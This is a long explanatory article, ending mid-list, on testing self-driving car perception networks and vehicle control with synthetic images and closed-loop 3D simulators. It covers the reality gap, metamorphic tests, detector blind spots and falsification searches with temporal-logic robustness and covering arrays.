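# Testing self-driving perception and vehicle control with synthetic images and 3D simulators

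## Driving networks, synthetic pictures and simulators: the background

A self-driving car runs software that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. Neural networks handle much of this processing. They find pedestrians and vehicles in camera images, and in some cars they also choose the steering angle. Engineers use a training procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to fit a large set of examples, instead of writing its rules themselves. It is hard to predict what the network will do with a picture unlike those examples. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, illustrate the size of such networks and their training sets with AlexNet, an early image classifier with 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images.

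Developers therefore have to test these networks, but testing on public roads is slow and dangerous. Showing that a car causes no more deaths than human drivers do would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, new software may need new evidence, and the failures that testers hope to find can injure people. Synthetic pictures and computer simulation remove the danger. They also let developers repeat a scene, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of a car, thousands of times in slightly different light. How well simulated results predict a car's behaviour on real streets has become a research field of its own.

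### From camera image to moving car

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h between two rows of parked cars when a pedestrian steps out. This car is the ego vehicle, meaning the one whose driving system is being tested, and any other vehicle in the scene is an agent vehicle. The ego vehicle's camera takes a picture and passes it to a detector, a neural network that marks and classifies objects in camera images or in lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). The detector returns a box around the pedestrian and a probability that the box contains a person. A planner works out a path for the next few seconds. A controller turns that path into brake, throttle and steering commands, the car slows, and the camera takes its next picture from a slightly different place.

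The virtual test car used by Tuncali and colleagues is simple enough to describe in full. A small neural network, SqueezeDet, detected objects and drew a box around each one in the image. A linear formula converted each box's position and size into a position on the road, and a tracking algorithm estimated where the object would go next. The car held a constant throttle when nothing was in the way. If an object was, or soon would be, within a set distance ahead, the controller braked as hard as it could, and if the predicted time to collision was also very short, it steered away. A small detection error carries through to the later steps. If the box around a pedestrian were too small, the formula would place the pedestrian too far away, and the car would brake late.

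Most full-size systems also use lidar, radar and a localization function that estimates the car's position. Tuncali and colleagues left out the other sensors and acknowledge that this made their car more dependent on its detector than a typical one.

An end-to-end network replaces some or all of the chain. In the purest version, it turns camera images into steering and pedal commands without first listing detected objects. One way to train such a network is to have it imitate a person. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a human driver used a real steering wheel and pedals to drive on simulated streets, keeping below 60 km/h and trying not to hit anything. The driver ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so a network could not have learned to stop at a red light from those recordings.

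The choice of architecture matters to testers because they can inspect the steps inside a modular chain. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, point out that testers can compare or swap detections, paths and commands at the boundaries between modules. But if testers feed the planner perfect detections, they learn nothing about how it copes with a detector's mistakes. An end-to-end network may have no boundaries between modules, which makes it much harder to find out which part of the job went wrong.

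### Synthetic pictures and 3D simulators

A synthetic image generator is a program that produces test pictures from chosen settings, such as the position of a car or the brightness. Because the program placed the car, it can also output the box that a perfect detector would draw, so nobody has to label the picture by hand. Some generators render a scene from 3D models, and others use networks trained on real photographs. Lambertenghi and colleagues count both kinds of picture as synthetic.

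Many researchers have looked for adversarial examples, in which tiny pixel changes fool a network. Tuncali and colleagues instead varied settings that could occur on a real street: the colour of a parked car, the walking speed of a pedestrian, and the presence of fog.

A 3D simulator also renders pictures, but it computes how everything in the scene moves as well. Tuncali and colleagues write it as a function:

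next state = sim(x, u, p, t)

Here x is the current state of the scene, including the position and speed of every vehicle and person. The inputs u act on this state, the parameters p are settings that stay fixed for the whole run, such as the fog and the car colours, and t is the time at which the next state applies. Applying the function repeatedly produces a trace, which is a list of states from the start of the run to the end. The scenario specifies the road, the weather, the road users and what they should do over time.

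Researchers most often use CARLA, which appeared in 45 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed. Other common choices are CarMaker and PreScan, both commercial products of the car industry; BeamNG, which shares its physics with a driving game; and Webots, a general robotics simulator that Tuncali and colleagues used. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) released CARLA as open source, with free digital models of streets, buildings and vehicles, and in the same paper used it to compare a modular driving system with two end-to-end networks.

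### One time step in a simulator

According to *CARJAN* (2025), CARLA's server handles the rendering, the physics and the interactions between objects, while a Python client program controls the road users and the weather. The driving software usually runs on the client's side too. Simulated time moves forward in steps. One step of the pedestrian test goes roughly as follows, though simulators differ in the order.

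1. The server renders what the ego vehicle's camera would record at this instant and sends the image to the client.
2. The driving software processes the image and sends back a command, for instance full braking.
3. The simulator moves the other road users. The pedestrian takes a fraction of a stride, and the agent vehicles follow a script, a set of traffic rules or a recording.
4. The physics engine applies the command to a vehicle dynamics model, the equations that turn steering, throttle and brake commands into motion, and checks whether anything has collided.

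The *Synchrony and time-step* page of CARLA's documentation uses an example step of 0.05 seconds, or twenty steps per simulated second. At 50 km/h, the ego vehicle travels about 70 centimetres in each step. That is too coarse for simulating tyres and suspension, so the physics engine divides each step into substeps of at most 0.01 seconds by default. The page shows that with longer substeps, a speed that should stay constant starts to fluctuate.

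Twenty steps may take more or less than one second of real time. By default, the server runs as fast as it can without waiting for the client, so a slow client may lose images or mix them up. In synchronous mode, the server stops after each step until the client sends a "tick", a message that it is ready. Testers generally want synchronous mode with a fixed step because they then know which image belongs to which moment.

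In synchronous mode, the simulator pauses while the detector processes each image. Unless the tester deliberately adds the delay, the brakes respond as if detection took no time. On a real street, if the detector needed 0.3 seconds for each image, the car would travel about four metres in that time.

Repeating a test exactly also takes some care. CARLA's notes for version 0.9.12 (2021) describe collisions as fully deterministic provided that the tester switches on synchronous mode and a fixed time step before loading the world, and sends commands in batches so that none gets lost. The current documentation adds that the tester must reload the world for every repetition, and its example also fixes the random seed of the traffic. Without these precautions, the same scenario may end in a collision in one run and a near miss in the next, even if the driving software has not changed.

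### Offline and closed-loop tests

In an offline, or "open-loop", test, the network processes fixed inputs, such as synthetic pictures or a recording from a real drive, and its outputs do not change what it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the system's steering and braking change the vehicle's motion and therefore what the system receives next. ISO/PAS 34506 (ISO, 2026), a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments, covers both configurations.

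Every test also needs an oracle, the rule for deciding whether the system passed. The resulting pass or failure is the test verdict. For a single picture, the oracle may compare the detector's box with the true one. In a closed-loop test, it usually checks the outcome of the drive. Tuncali and colleagues required that the ego vehicle hit nothing while moving faster than a small threshold speed, so a pedestrian walking into a stationary car does not count as a failure.

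Offline and closed-loop tests can give different results for the same network. For example, an end-to-end network might steer one degree too far to the right. Offline, on a recording of a human driver, the tester sees a one-degree error on every frame, which looks harmless, and every frame shows the street from the middle of the lane. In closed loop, a car heading one degree off course at 50 km/h drifts sideways by about 24 centimetres a second, so its camera is soon taking pictures from near the kerb. Whether the network recovers depends on how it handles those pictures, which are not in the recording.

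A detector can also fail an offline test without causing a collision. If it misses a pedestrian sixty metres away in two frames, it has failed on those frames, but the car may still stop in plenty of time. Tuncali and colleagues found that the same kind of mistake could end with or without a collision. In one run, SqueezeDet failed to detect a white car ahead, but the ego vehicle still steered clear of it. After they changed only the continuous settings (the starting positions of two cars and the pedestrian's speed), missed detections of the white car led to a rear-end collision.

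Offline tests are still useful because they take few resources and show directly what the detector gets wrong. Tuncali and colleagues describe earlier work in which Tommaso Dreossi and others searched still images for likely detector failures, then ran closed-loop simulations to see which ones made the car unsafe.

### How much of the car is real

Closed-loop tests need not be entirely virtual. Engineers name four arrangements after the thing that they put "in the loop".

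| Arrangement | Driving software | Onboard computer | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | A model of it | None | Simulated | Simulated |
| Software-in-the-loop | Real | None, usually a desktop machine or server | Simulated | Simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real | Real | Usually simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Real | Real | Partly or wholly virtual |

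In a vehicle-in-the-loop test of the pedestrian scenario, a real car drives on an empty track while a computer inserts a virtual pedestrian into its camera feed. The brakes, tyres and asphalt are real, and no pedestrian can get hurt. But the image of the pedestrian is synthetic, so a good result is evidence about braking and much weaker evidence that the detector would find a real person. ISO calls hardware- and vehicle-in-the-loop testing hybrid techniques, which seems right.

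The labels are also less precise than the table suggests. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that the labels do not specify which components are real in a given experiment, and they propose listing six separately: the scenario (the road and the weather), the actors (other road users), perception, localization, actuation (including the vehicle's motion), and the computer that runs the driving software. Real data can also be recorded, but a recording, such as a lidar scan from an earlier drive, cannot react to what the ego vehicle does during the test.

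### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. If a simulated car stops two metres short of a pedestrian, and a real car on the same street at the same speed stops one metre short, the gap is one metre. Both cars pass the test, so in this case the gap does not change the result.

False confidence means that the system passes in simulation but fails in reality. If the simulated road has more grip than a real wet one, the virtual car can stop in time when the real car would hit the pedestrian. A false alarm means that the system fails in simulation but passes in reality. For example, the detector may miss a virtual pedestrian whose coat has an odd, flat texture, so the virtual car drives on, even though the same detector would find a real person in a real coat.

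A false alarm wastes engineers' time on a fault in the simulator. False confidence is worse, because the failure stays hidden until somebody repeats the test physically or the car meets the situation on a road. Testers can guard against it by requiring a larger margin, such as stopping at least three metres short, but then more cars that are fine will fail. For this reason, Lambertenghi and colleagues ask researchers to report how often each kind of disagreement occurs.

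A visible difference between simulation and reality does not show which of these errors will follow, if either does. The difference changes a test's verdict only if it alters the driving system's behaviour enough to turn a pass into a failure or a failure into a pass. Better-looking images may not change the car's behaviour at all. A delay of a tenth of a second, which no viewer would notice, can decide a test in which the car only just stops.

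### What testers use a result for

How much the reality gap matters depends on how the result will be used. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish four uses, which need different evidence: finding failures, comparing versions of a driving system, deciding whether a system passes, and estimating risk.

Finding failures is the use of a simulator that depends least on its accuracy. If a simulator produces fifty collisions and only ten of them also happen with a real car, the developers still have ten real faults to repair, though they need a way to tell which ten and will have wasted some effort on the rest. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because the simulator may leave out whatever would have caused one.

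Developers can use an inaccurate simulator to compare an old version of the software with a new one if its errors affect both in the same way. Brakes that are slightly too good, for example, improve both versions' results about equally. The comparison becomes unreliable if the change to the software itself interacts with the simulator. Tuncali and colleagues trained SqueezeDet further on images from their own virtual scenes, which was sensible for their purpose, but a detector may improve on such images without improving on a real street.

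Using a simulator to decide whether a system passes is more demanding, because the simulated result has to match the physical one even in close cases. Agreement on a hundred easy stops is little evidence that the two will agree when the car stops twenty centimetres from the pedestrian.

Estimating risk also requires knowing how often each situation occurs in traffic. If a tester searches for dangerous scenarios and the car crashes in 5% of them, the tester cannot infer what share of encounters with pedestrians in traffic would end in a crash, because the search selected scenarios for being dangerous. Running more simulations doesn't correct this bias, nor does it correct modelling errors, such as a virtual road with too much grip, because they affect every run.

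## Testing perception networks on synthetic pictures

The simplest offline test shows the network a single synthetic picture. Some generators compose the picture from parts, so the tester knows the right answer. Others alter a real photograph, for instance by adding rain. The result may look more natural, but the tester has to assume what the right answer is.

### A picture from three numbers

KITTI, a public dataset filmed from a car in and around Karlsruhe, has frames 1242 pixels wide and 375 pixels high. With three colour values per pixel, each frame is a list of about 1.4 million numbers. The space of possible frames is too large to search evenly, and nearly every image in it is coloured noise.

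In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) searched over a handful of settings. They call the set of possible settings the modification space. In their example it is the cube [0,1]³, so each point is three numbers between 0 and 1. The first sets how far to the right a car is on the road, the second sets its distance from the camera, and the third sets how much the contrast is lowered. A function γ turns the point into a full-size picture. γ(0,0,0) shows the car on the left, close up and in high contrast, while γ(1,1,1) shows it on the right, far away and in low contrast. The road and the car model stay the same.

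A car also has to shrink as it moves away for the picture to look realistic. The program slides the car along a line towards the vanishing point, where the edges of a straight road seem to meet, and scales it down while keeping its proportions. Halfway along the line, the car is half its original height, as it would look at twice the distance. Equal steps along the line represent longer and longer stretches of road as the car nears the vanishing point.

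The program repeatedly picks a point in the cube, makes the matching picture, runs the detector on it and stores the point with the detector's output. It stops when it has found a failure, made a set number of pictures or covered enough of the cube.

### Choosing the points

Random points form clumps and leave gaps, so they could miss a small blind spot. Dreossi and colleagues used a Halton sequence, which fills space more evenly. In one dimension, it repeatedly divides the line by two, giving 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, with new points falling into the gaps between old ones. For the second and third dimensions, it divides by three and by five, so the first points in the cube are (1/2, 1/3, 1/5), (1/4, 2/3, 2/5) and (3/4, 1/9, 3/5).

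Discrepancy measures how uneven a set of points is. For a box J inside the cube and N points in total, it is

D(J) = | (number of points in J) / N − volume of J |

The box that contains all cars in the left half of the road and the far half of the picture, at any contrast, has a volume of 1/4. If 300 of 1,000 points fall into it, the discrepancy is |0.30 − 0.25| = 0.05. The star discrepancy is the largest such value over all boxes, and a Halton sequence keeps it low.

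Even coverage gets expensive quickly. Ten values for each of three settings make 1,000 pictures, but ten values for each of ten settings make ten billion. For such cases, Dreossi and colleagues propose a guided search. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses the scores so far to predict the detector's score at an untested point u. It returns a mean μ(u) and a standard deviation σ(u), which grows with distance from the points already tested. The next picture comes from the point with the lowest value of

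μ(u) − √β · σ(u)

where β sets how much the search values uncertainty. Suppose √β is 2. A point with a predicted score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05 gets 0.5. Another point has a better predicted score, 0.7, but a standard deviation of 0.2, so it gets 0.3 and the program tests it first. This "lower confidence bound" sends the search both to places where the detector probably does badly and to places that nobody has looked at yet. The price is the bias of any search for failures: the share of tested points that fail is no longer a fair summary even of the cube.

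### Scoring a box, and two blind spots

Testers usually score a detection by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a car is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far right and 10 too low. The boxes share 80 × 40 = 3,200 pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 3,200 = 6,800 pixels, so the IoU is 0.47. This detection would narrowly fail at the common threshold of 0.5.

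The same error in pixels lowers the IoU more for a small object than for a large one. If a distant pedestrian is 10 pixels wide and 30 high, a sideways error of 4 pixels reduces the IoU to 180/420, or 0.43.

Dreossi and colleagues used a Halton sequence to place a Honda Civic on a country road in 1,000 pictures, then ran two detectors on them. SqueezeDet generally gave accurate boxes with high confidence, but it had a blind spot for cars on the right at middle distance. YOLO, a general-purpose detector, got worse as the car moved away and had a blind spot on the far left.

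They rightly limit these findings to that background and car model. A cluster of failures in one part of the picture might come from the car's position, but it might equally come from something in the background there or from the way the car blends into it. Repeating the test on a second road would help separate these explanations. Still, testing a thousand pictures takes very little work and is a useful start for finding out where to look next.

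### Adding rain to real photographs

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest to test end-to-end networks that output a steering angle. It takes photographs from a real drive and changes them in nine ways: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain. It adds the fog and rain with Photoshop filters.

Nobody has recorded the correct steering angle for the changed photograph. Software testers have an old answer to this problem, the metamorphic relation, which states how a program's output should respond to a known change of input. A tester who has no table of sines can still check that sin(−x) = −sin(x). For a steering network, the argument is that rain does not bend the road, so the angle should hardly change. DeepTest makes "hardly" precise by accepting an answer if

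(human angle − network's angle on the changed photo)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unchanged photographs, and the tester chooses the tolerance λ. The less accurate the network is on those photographs, the larger the errors it is allowed. The allowed error can also be large in absolute terms. Chauffeur, one of the networks in the study, had an MSE of 0.06. If that figure was computed from the study's scaled angles, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, then λ = 5 allows the network to differ from the human's angle by nearly 14 degrees.

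Tian and colleagues tested three networks that had finished second, third and sixth in a public competition run by Udacity, an online school. With the error tolerance λ set to 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. Rambo made 4,112 of these, nearly two thirds, in artificial fog, where Chauffeur made 201. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts the errors in rain from 6,133 to 63, and those in fog from 9,018 to 2,801. Because the totals depend so heavily on the tolerance, Rambo's trouble with fog is more informative than the overall number of errors.

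DeepTest also selected which changes to combine, favoring combinations that raised neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test picture. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a test suite should run every line of code. In Chauffeur's image-processing network, guided combinations raised coverage from 46% to 88%. It is less clear whether higher coverage means testing more kinds of driving, since the correlation between coverage and steering angle was 0.78 for one network but only about −0.1 for the other two.

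In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) criticized DeepTest's synthetic pictures as unrealistic. The fog looked to them like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and the rain was a set of lines, whereas real rain wets the camera and blurs the view. With such pictures, a wrong steering angle might be the fault of either the network or the test.

Zhang and colleagues instead used a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones. They trained it on sunny frames from Udacity's drives, plus 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube. The method does not need pictures of the same street in both kinds of weather. (Developers also use such networks to make simulator images look more like photographs.) The researchers then turned the sunny frames into snowy and rainy ones and counted how often the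 steering angle changed by more than a fixed bound.

| Network | Snow, change over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's results in rain are odd. Every change in steering angle over 10 degrees was also over 40 degrees, although Tian and colleagues give the largest angle in Udacity's data as 25 degrees to either side. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Autumn performs poorly because it keeps no memory of earlier frames. But Autumn works from optical flow, the apparent motion between one frame and the next. A generator that repaints every frame separately could add false motion, in which case the generator would have caused many of these failures.

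### Is the test picture a fair one?

Tian and colleagues checked their reported errors by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false because the steering was safe. This check does not settle the broader question raised in DeepRoad, because a network may steer badly in artificial fog, as reported, and still cope with real fog. Retraining has the same limit. After Tian and colleagues retrained one network on their synthetic weather, its mean squared error in fog fell from 0.18 to 0.10, but the test pictures had the same artificial fog as the training pictures.

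In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) distinguish invalid test pictures from unrealistic ones. They call a picture valid if someone who knows the field can confidently give it a label from that field. A square-root function can reject an invalid input such as −4, but a network that classifies animals will name an animal even when the picture shows a car. A valid picture can still be unrealistic, since a heavily edited dog may look very strange but still obviously be a dog.

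One study evaluated five generators on three image-classification tasks, using 220 human assessors and two automated validators. The validators accepted 84% of the generated pictures and agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time. However, some valid pictures no longer matched their expected label. For example, a generator might deform a handwritten 4 until people read it as a 9. If the network then answers "9", the test wrongly counts this as an error.

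None of these tasks involved driving, so the percentages do not apply to it. But Riccio and Tonella found that the validators performed poorly on detailed images, so they may also perform poorly on street scenes. The validators learn to reconstruct the original training pictures and reject whatever they reconstruct badly. They can therefore also reject a valid picture because it is unusual, and safety testers often want unusual pictures.

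The changed label is a problem for steering tests. If DeepTest shifts a photograph sideways, the car seems to be in a different place in its lane, and the right steering angle may change too. To allow for this, Tian and colleagues counted errors from the simple changes only where the network's average error stayed close to its error on the original photographs. This filter removes many unfair tests, but if a network steered badly in every brightened photograph, its average error would rise and the filter would discard evidence of a real weakness.

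### The same scene twice

A more direct check is to run a detector on real and synthetic versions of the same scene. In *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms*, Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) set up one traffic scenario on a proving ground and rebuilt it in two simulators, covering day, night, fog and rain. They then ran a series-production detector on all the videos. Because the scenario is the same, differences in the detector's scores measure the reality gap in perception for that scenario.

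In 2024, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues made such a comparison in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, using a small and a large version of YOLOv8, both trained on ordinary photographs. The first test used five KITTI drives and their frame-by-frame virtual copies. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses vehicles or reports ones that are not there. The IoU threshold was a lenient 0.25.

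The easiest and hardest drives were the same in the virtual copies as in reality. The small detector scored 0.82 on the real forest road and 0.79 on its copy, and 0.36 on the real busy urban intersection and 0.35 on its copy. The match was looser for the three drives in between, and their order changed. A crowded urban street, for example, scored 0.70 in reality but only 0.55 in the copy.

Some of that difference comes from which cars were marked or included, rather than from how the pictures look. On the crowded street, human annotators had marked 2,898 vehicles, while the graphics engine had automatically marked 5,327, including cars almost completely hidden behind others. The large detector was therefore penalized in the real frames for finding hidden cars that the annotators had skipped, and in the virtual frames for missing cars that a person could hardly see. The virtual copies also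 left out some cars. A tester who compares only the final scores would attribute the whole difference to the rendering.

For the second test, Fokkinga and colleagues filmed an intersection in Eindhoven and rebuilt it in a game engine, with vehicles in random places. They used 60 real and 1,000 simulated frames for each condition.

| Condition | Real, small detector | Real, large detector | Simulated, small detector | Simulated, large detector |
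|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Daylight, rain | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Night | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

In reality, darkness alone made little difference to either detector, but scores dropped clearly when it rained at night. In the simulation, darkness lowered the scores and rain had no further effect. A developer with only the simulated results would correctly conclude that rainy nights are hard, but would then work on the wrong cause. The large detector's real and simulated scores for rainy nights nearly agree (0.61 and 0.59), even though the simulator gets the separate effects of darkness and rain wrong.

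The study used only sixty real frames from one camera and covered only cars, trucks and buses. Fokkinga and colleagues conclude that simulation can approximate real performance, but that they have no reliable way to check this for a new scene without real, annotated pictures of it. This makes synthetic pictures less appealing, since developers use them largely because they lack real ones.

### Pedestrians

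People are harder to imitate than cars because they bend, carry things and wear all sorts of clothes. In *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, Hagn (2024) used synthetic people to look for gaps in what detectors had learned from real photographs.

A detector may miss a person just because the person is tiny or mostly hidden. To exclude these cases, Hagn trained a separate classifier on measurements such as a person's size, distance, contrast and visible area. It predicted whether a detector trained on synthetic scenes would find that person. Hagn then ran detectors trained on two sets of real street photographs, CityPersons and EuroCity Persons. When one of these detectors missed a person the classifier had predicted would be found, Hagn counted the miss as a gap in the training photographs.

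This method found 23 gaps for CityPersons and 15 for EuroCity Persons. The detectors tended to miss people who were kneeling or sitting, and did worst on sitting children. They also often missed a man in traditional Arabian clothing, plausibly because they had been trained on European streets.

Hagn claims that, with improved rendering, such a failure must come from the detector or its training data, not from the difference between synthetic and real pictures. That seems too strong, because the classifier learned what is detectable from a detector that was itself trained on synthetic people. If a figure's clothing looks wrong in a way that causes errors only in a detector trained on real photographs, the method would still report a gap in the training photographs. Testing the detector on photographs of real people in the same poses and clothes would settle the question, and the photographs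 would be easy enough to take.

*Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026), a study of pedestrians in the dark, ran a check of this kind on a recent detector that works on raw camera data. On real photographs, the detector did about equally well at all light levels, but this apparent robustness rested on very few dark cases. Fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people in the test set appeared very dark in the images, with an average of under 100 electrons per pixel (light releases electrons in the sensor, so their number measures brightness).

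Pais and colleagues darkened photographs of 500 brightly lit people step by step, adding the noise that the sensor would produce at each level. Average precision fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons to 10% or less at 10 electrons, and below 3.5 electrons the detector detected no one. They kept the camera's amplification fixed, but a real camera would normally increase it at night, so the results probably overstate how badly a complete system would do.

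They then paired real dark pedestrians with artificially darkened ones of similar size and brightness, this time matching the amplification. On most measures, the detector did about equally well on both groups. Darkening without realistic noise matched the real photographs less well. The two groups differed at a strict IoU threshold of 0.8, perhaps because the detector picked up some remaining artificiality or because the annotators drew less accurate boxes in the real dark photographs. The method works as well as it does partly because the person, the pose and the street all come from a real photograph.

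Other work from 2026 instead trains networks on synthetic data and tests them on real data, with poor results. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) compares versions of YOLO26 on 500 real roadside images. The version trained on pictures from CARLA reached an average IoU of 0.54 with the true boxes, against 0.80 for the version trained on ordinary photographs. *UnrealEvent* (2026) describes a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. When trained only on synthetic data, the detector missed about 90% of real pedestrians and 87% of real vehicles. All the synthetic pedestrians came from one body model with one default appearance.

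These numbers do not measure how misleading a *test* on synthetic pictures would be. A detector trained on real photographs has seen a much wider range of people, and Fokkinga's results suggest that such detectors can handle rendered vehicles reasonably well. But a test that uses only one body model also lacks variety, and a thousand successful detections of the same figure are mostly evidence about that figure.

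Sometimes a detector trained on synthetic data fails on real data because the box sizes differ, not because the graphics are unrealistic, so box sizes are worth comparing first. In the lidar paper *Solution for UCF UrbanTwin V2X-Real Track* (2026), a typical box around a real pedestrian measures 0.74 × 0.72 metres on the ground, while the synthetic boxes measure 1.84 × 0.80 metres. Even with perfect alignment, their IoU could reach only about 0.35, so a detector trained on one size would fail on the other at a threshold of 0.5. Resizing the synthetic pedestrians and thinning out their lidar points raised average precision on real pedestrians from zero to 0.14.

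### From a failing picture to a crash

Suppose that a detector fails on 20 of 1,000 evenly spread pictures, and that a check with real photographs confirms the weakness. The detector fails in about 2% of the modification space. To turn that into a share of real cars missed, the tester has to weight every setting by how often it occurs:

failure rate in traffic = sum of p(m) over all failing settings m

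where p(m) is the share of real encounters with setting m. If the blind spot lies where parked cars usually stand, it may affect one car in ten. If it needs a rare combination of position and contrast, it may affect one in a hundred thousand. The generator cannot supply p(m), which has to come from recordings of traffic.

Whether a failure leads to a crash depends on how long it lasts. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop. If a pedestrian stands in the road 40 metres ahead, the detector can miss the person for about two seconds, or 40 frames at 20 frames per second, before braking comes too late. If the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, it has about four frames. (Both figures ignore all other delays.)

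A detector with a blind spot in one part of the picture may miss a pedestrian for only a few frames, because the pedestrian's position in the picture changes as the car approaches. A detector that does not recognise sitting children may well miss the same child in all 40 frames. The two failures look the same in a single picture, so telling them apart takes a sequence of pictures or a closed-loop test.

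## Searching for crashes in closed-loop 3D simulation

A closed-loop simulation shows whether a missed detection lasts long enough to cause a crash. But each run takes far longer than running a detector on one picture, so testers must choose their runs carefully. Many use falsification, a search for a scenario in which the system violates a requirement. They write the requirement as a formula, score each run by how close it came to a violation, and use the scores to pick the next run.

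### A jaywalker between parked cars

Tuncali and colleagues built a program of this kind, Sim-ATAV, around the simple virtual car described earlier, with its single camera and SqueezeDet detector. In their Webots scene, the virtual car drives down a one-way street with parked cars on both sides. Another car has stopped ahead of it for two pedestrians at a crosswalk. A third pedestrian steps out between two parked cars, crosses in front of the virtual car as far as the leftmost lane, then turns round and walks back.

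Sixteen settings vary from run to run. Five of the other cars can each be one of five models in one of five colours, and the jaywalker's shirt and trousers can each be one of five colours. Fog is on or off. The ego vehicle's starting position, the position of one parked car and the jaywalker's speed vary continuously.

### The requirement as a formula

Signal temporal logic is a notation for statements about quantities that change over time, such as speeds and distances. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". A subscript limits either one to a period, so ◇[0,1] means "at some moment within the next second". Apart from one technical term, the requirement for the street scene is

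□ ( v > ε₁ → dᵢ ≥ ε₂ for every object i in front of the car )

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, dᵢ is the distance from its front bumper to object i, and ε₁ and ε₂ are small thresholds. In words, whenever the car is moving, nothing in front of it may be closer than ε₂.

A pass or fail result gives a search little guidance, since a car that stops ten metres short of a pedestrian and one that stops ten centimetres short both pass. The robustness value measures how far a run was from violating the requirement, and is negative if the run violated it. For the simpler requirement □(d ≥ 1), which means the car must always stay at least one metre away, the value at each moment is d − 1, and the value for the whole run is the smallest of these. If the distance shrinks from 20 metres to 2.5 before the pedestrian moves away, the robustness value is 1.5. If it shrinks to 0.4 metres, the value is −0.6.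 When two conditions are joined by "and", the robustness value is the smaller of their two values, and for "or" it is the larger. "Not" reverses the sign.

The robustness value is also a safety margin. If it is 1.5, any other run whose distances differ from this run's by less than 1.5 metres throughout will pass too. Testers could use this margin to allow for the reality gap if they knew how much simulated and real distances can differ. When a requirement concerns both distance and speed, the formula compares metres with metres per second, so the tester's choice of scale affects which failures a search finds first.

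### Barely hit or barely missed

An ordinary falsification search minimises the robustness value ρ, so it looks for the worst violation. Tuncali and colleagues instead minimised |ρ|, the distance of ρ from zero. In their set-up, a fast collision scores far below zero and a slow one just below it. Their controller was so simple that bad crashes were easy to find. Runs near zero, which they call glancing cases, were harder to find and more useful to designers, because they show the limits of the car's abilities. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) likewise searches for the boundary between passing and failing behaviour.

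In glancing cases, even a small difference between simulation and reality can change the result, so it makes sense to repeat them in physical tests before drawing conclusions.

### Covering 31 billion combinations with 47 runs

If the three continuous settings take four values each, the sixteen settings have 5¹² × 2 × 4³ combinations, or about 31 billion. Each run in a later Sim-ATAV experiment took about 40 seconds. At that rate, trying every combination would take almost 40,000 years.

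A covering array is a much shorter list of tests, based on the assumption that most failures depend on only a few settings at once. The version used here contains every pair of values from different settings at least once. Two settings with five values each have 25 pairs of values, and the twelve five-valued settings form 66 pairs of settings, for 1,650 pairs of values. Pairs that involve fog, the two positions or the walking speed add 912, for a total of 2,562. Each run has sixteen settings, so it covers 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. Tuncali and colleagues covered all 2,562 with 47 runs.

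If SqueezeDet always misses a particular parked car when it is white and there is fog, at least one of the 47 runs will include that combination, though the miss may not cause a collision in that run. But if a failure needs three particular values, the array may not include that combination. The settings allow 55,080 combinations of three values, and 47 runs can include at most 26,320 of them, fewer than half.

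*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four values found more than 90% of failures in ordinary software. It isn't obvious that neural networks behave the same way. The paper shows a detector that found both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When the car and trousers were changed to white, it missed the car. With a different model of white car, it found the car but missed the pedestrian. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the one missed car that the detector had trouble with white cars.

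### Does guiding the search help?

The 2018 experiment compared three ways to spend 200 simulations:

- Random search picks all sixteen settings at random every time.
- Covering array plus random search starts with the 47 runs of the array and takes the one closest to zero. It keeps that run's colours, car models and fog setting, and tries random values for the continuous settings. After at most 50 attempts it moves on to the next-best run from the array.
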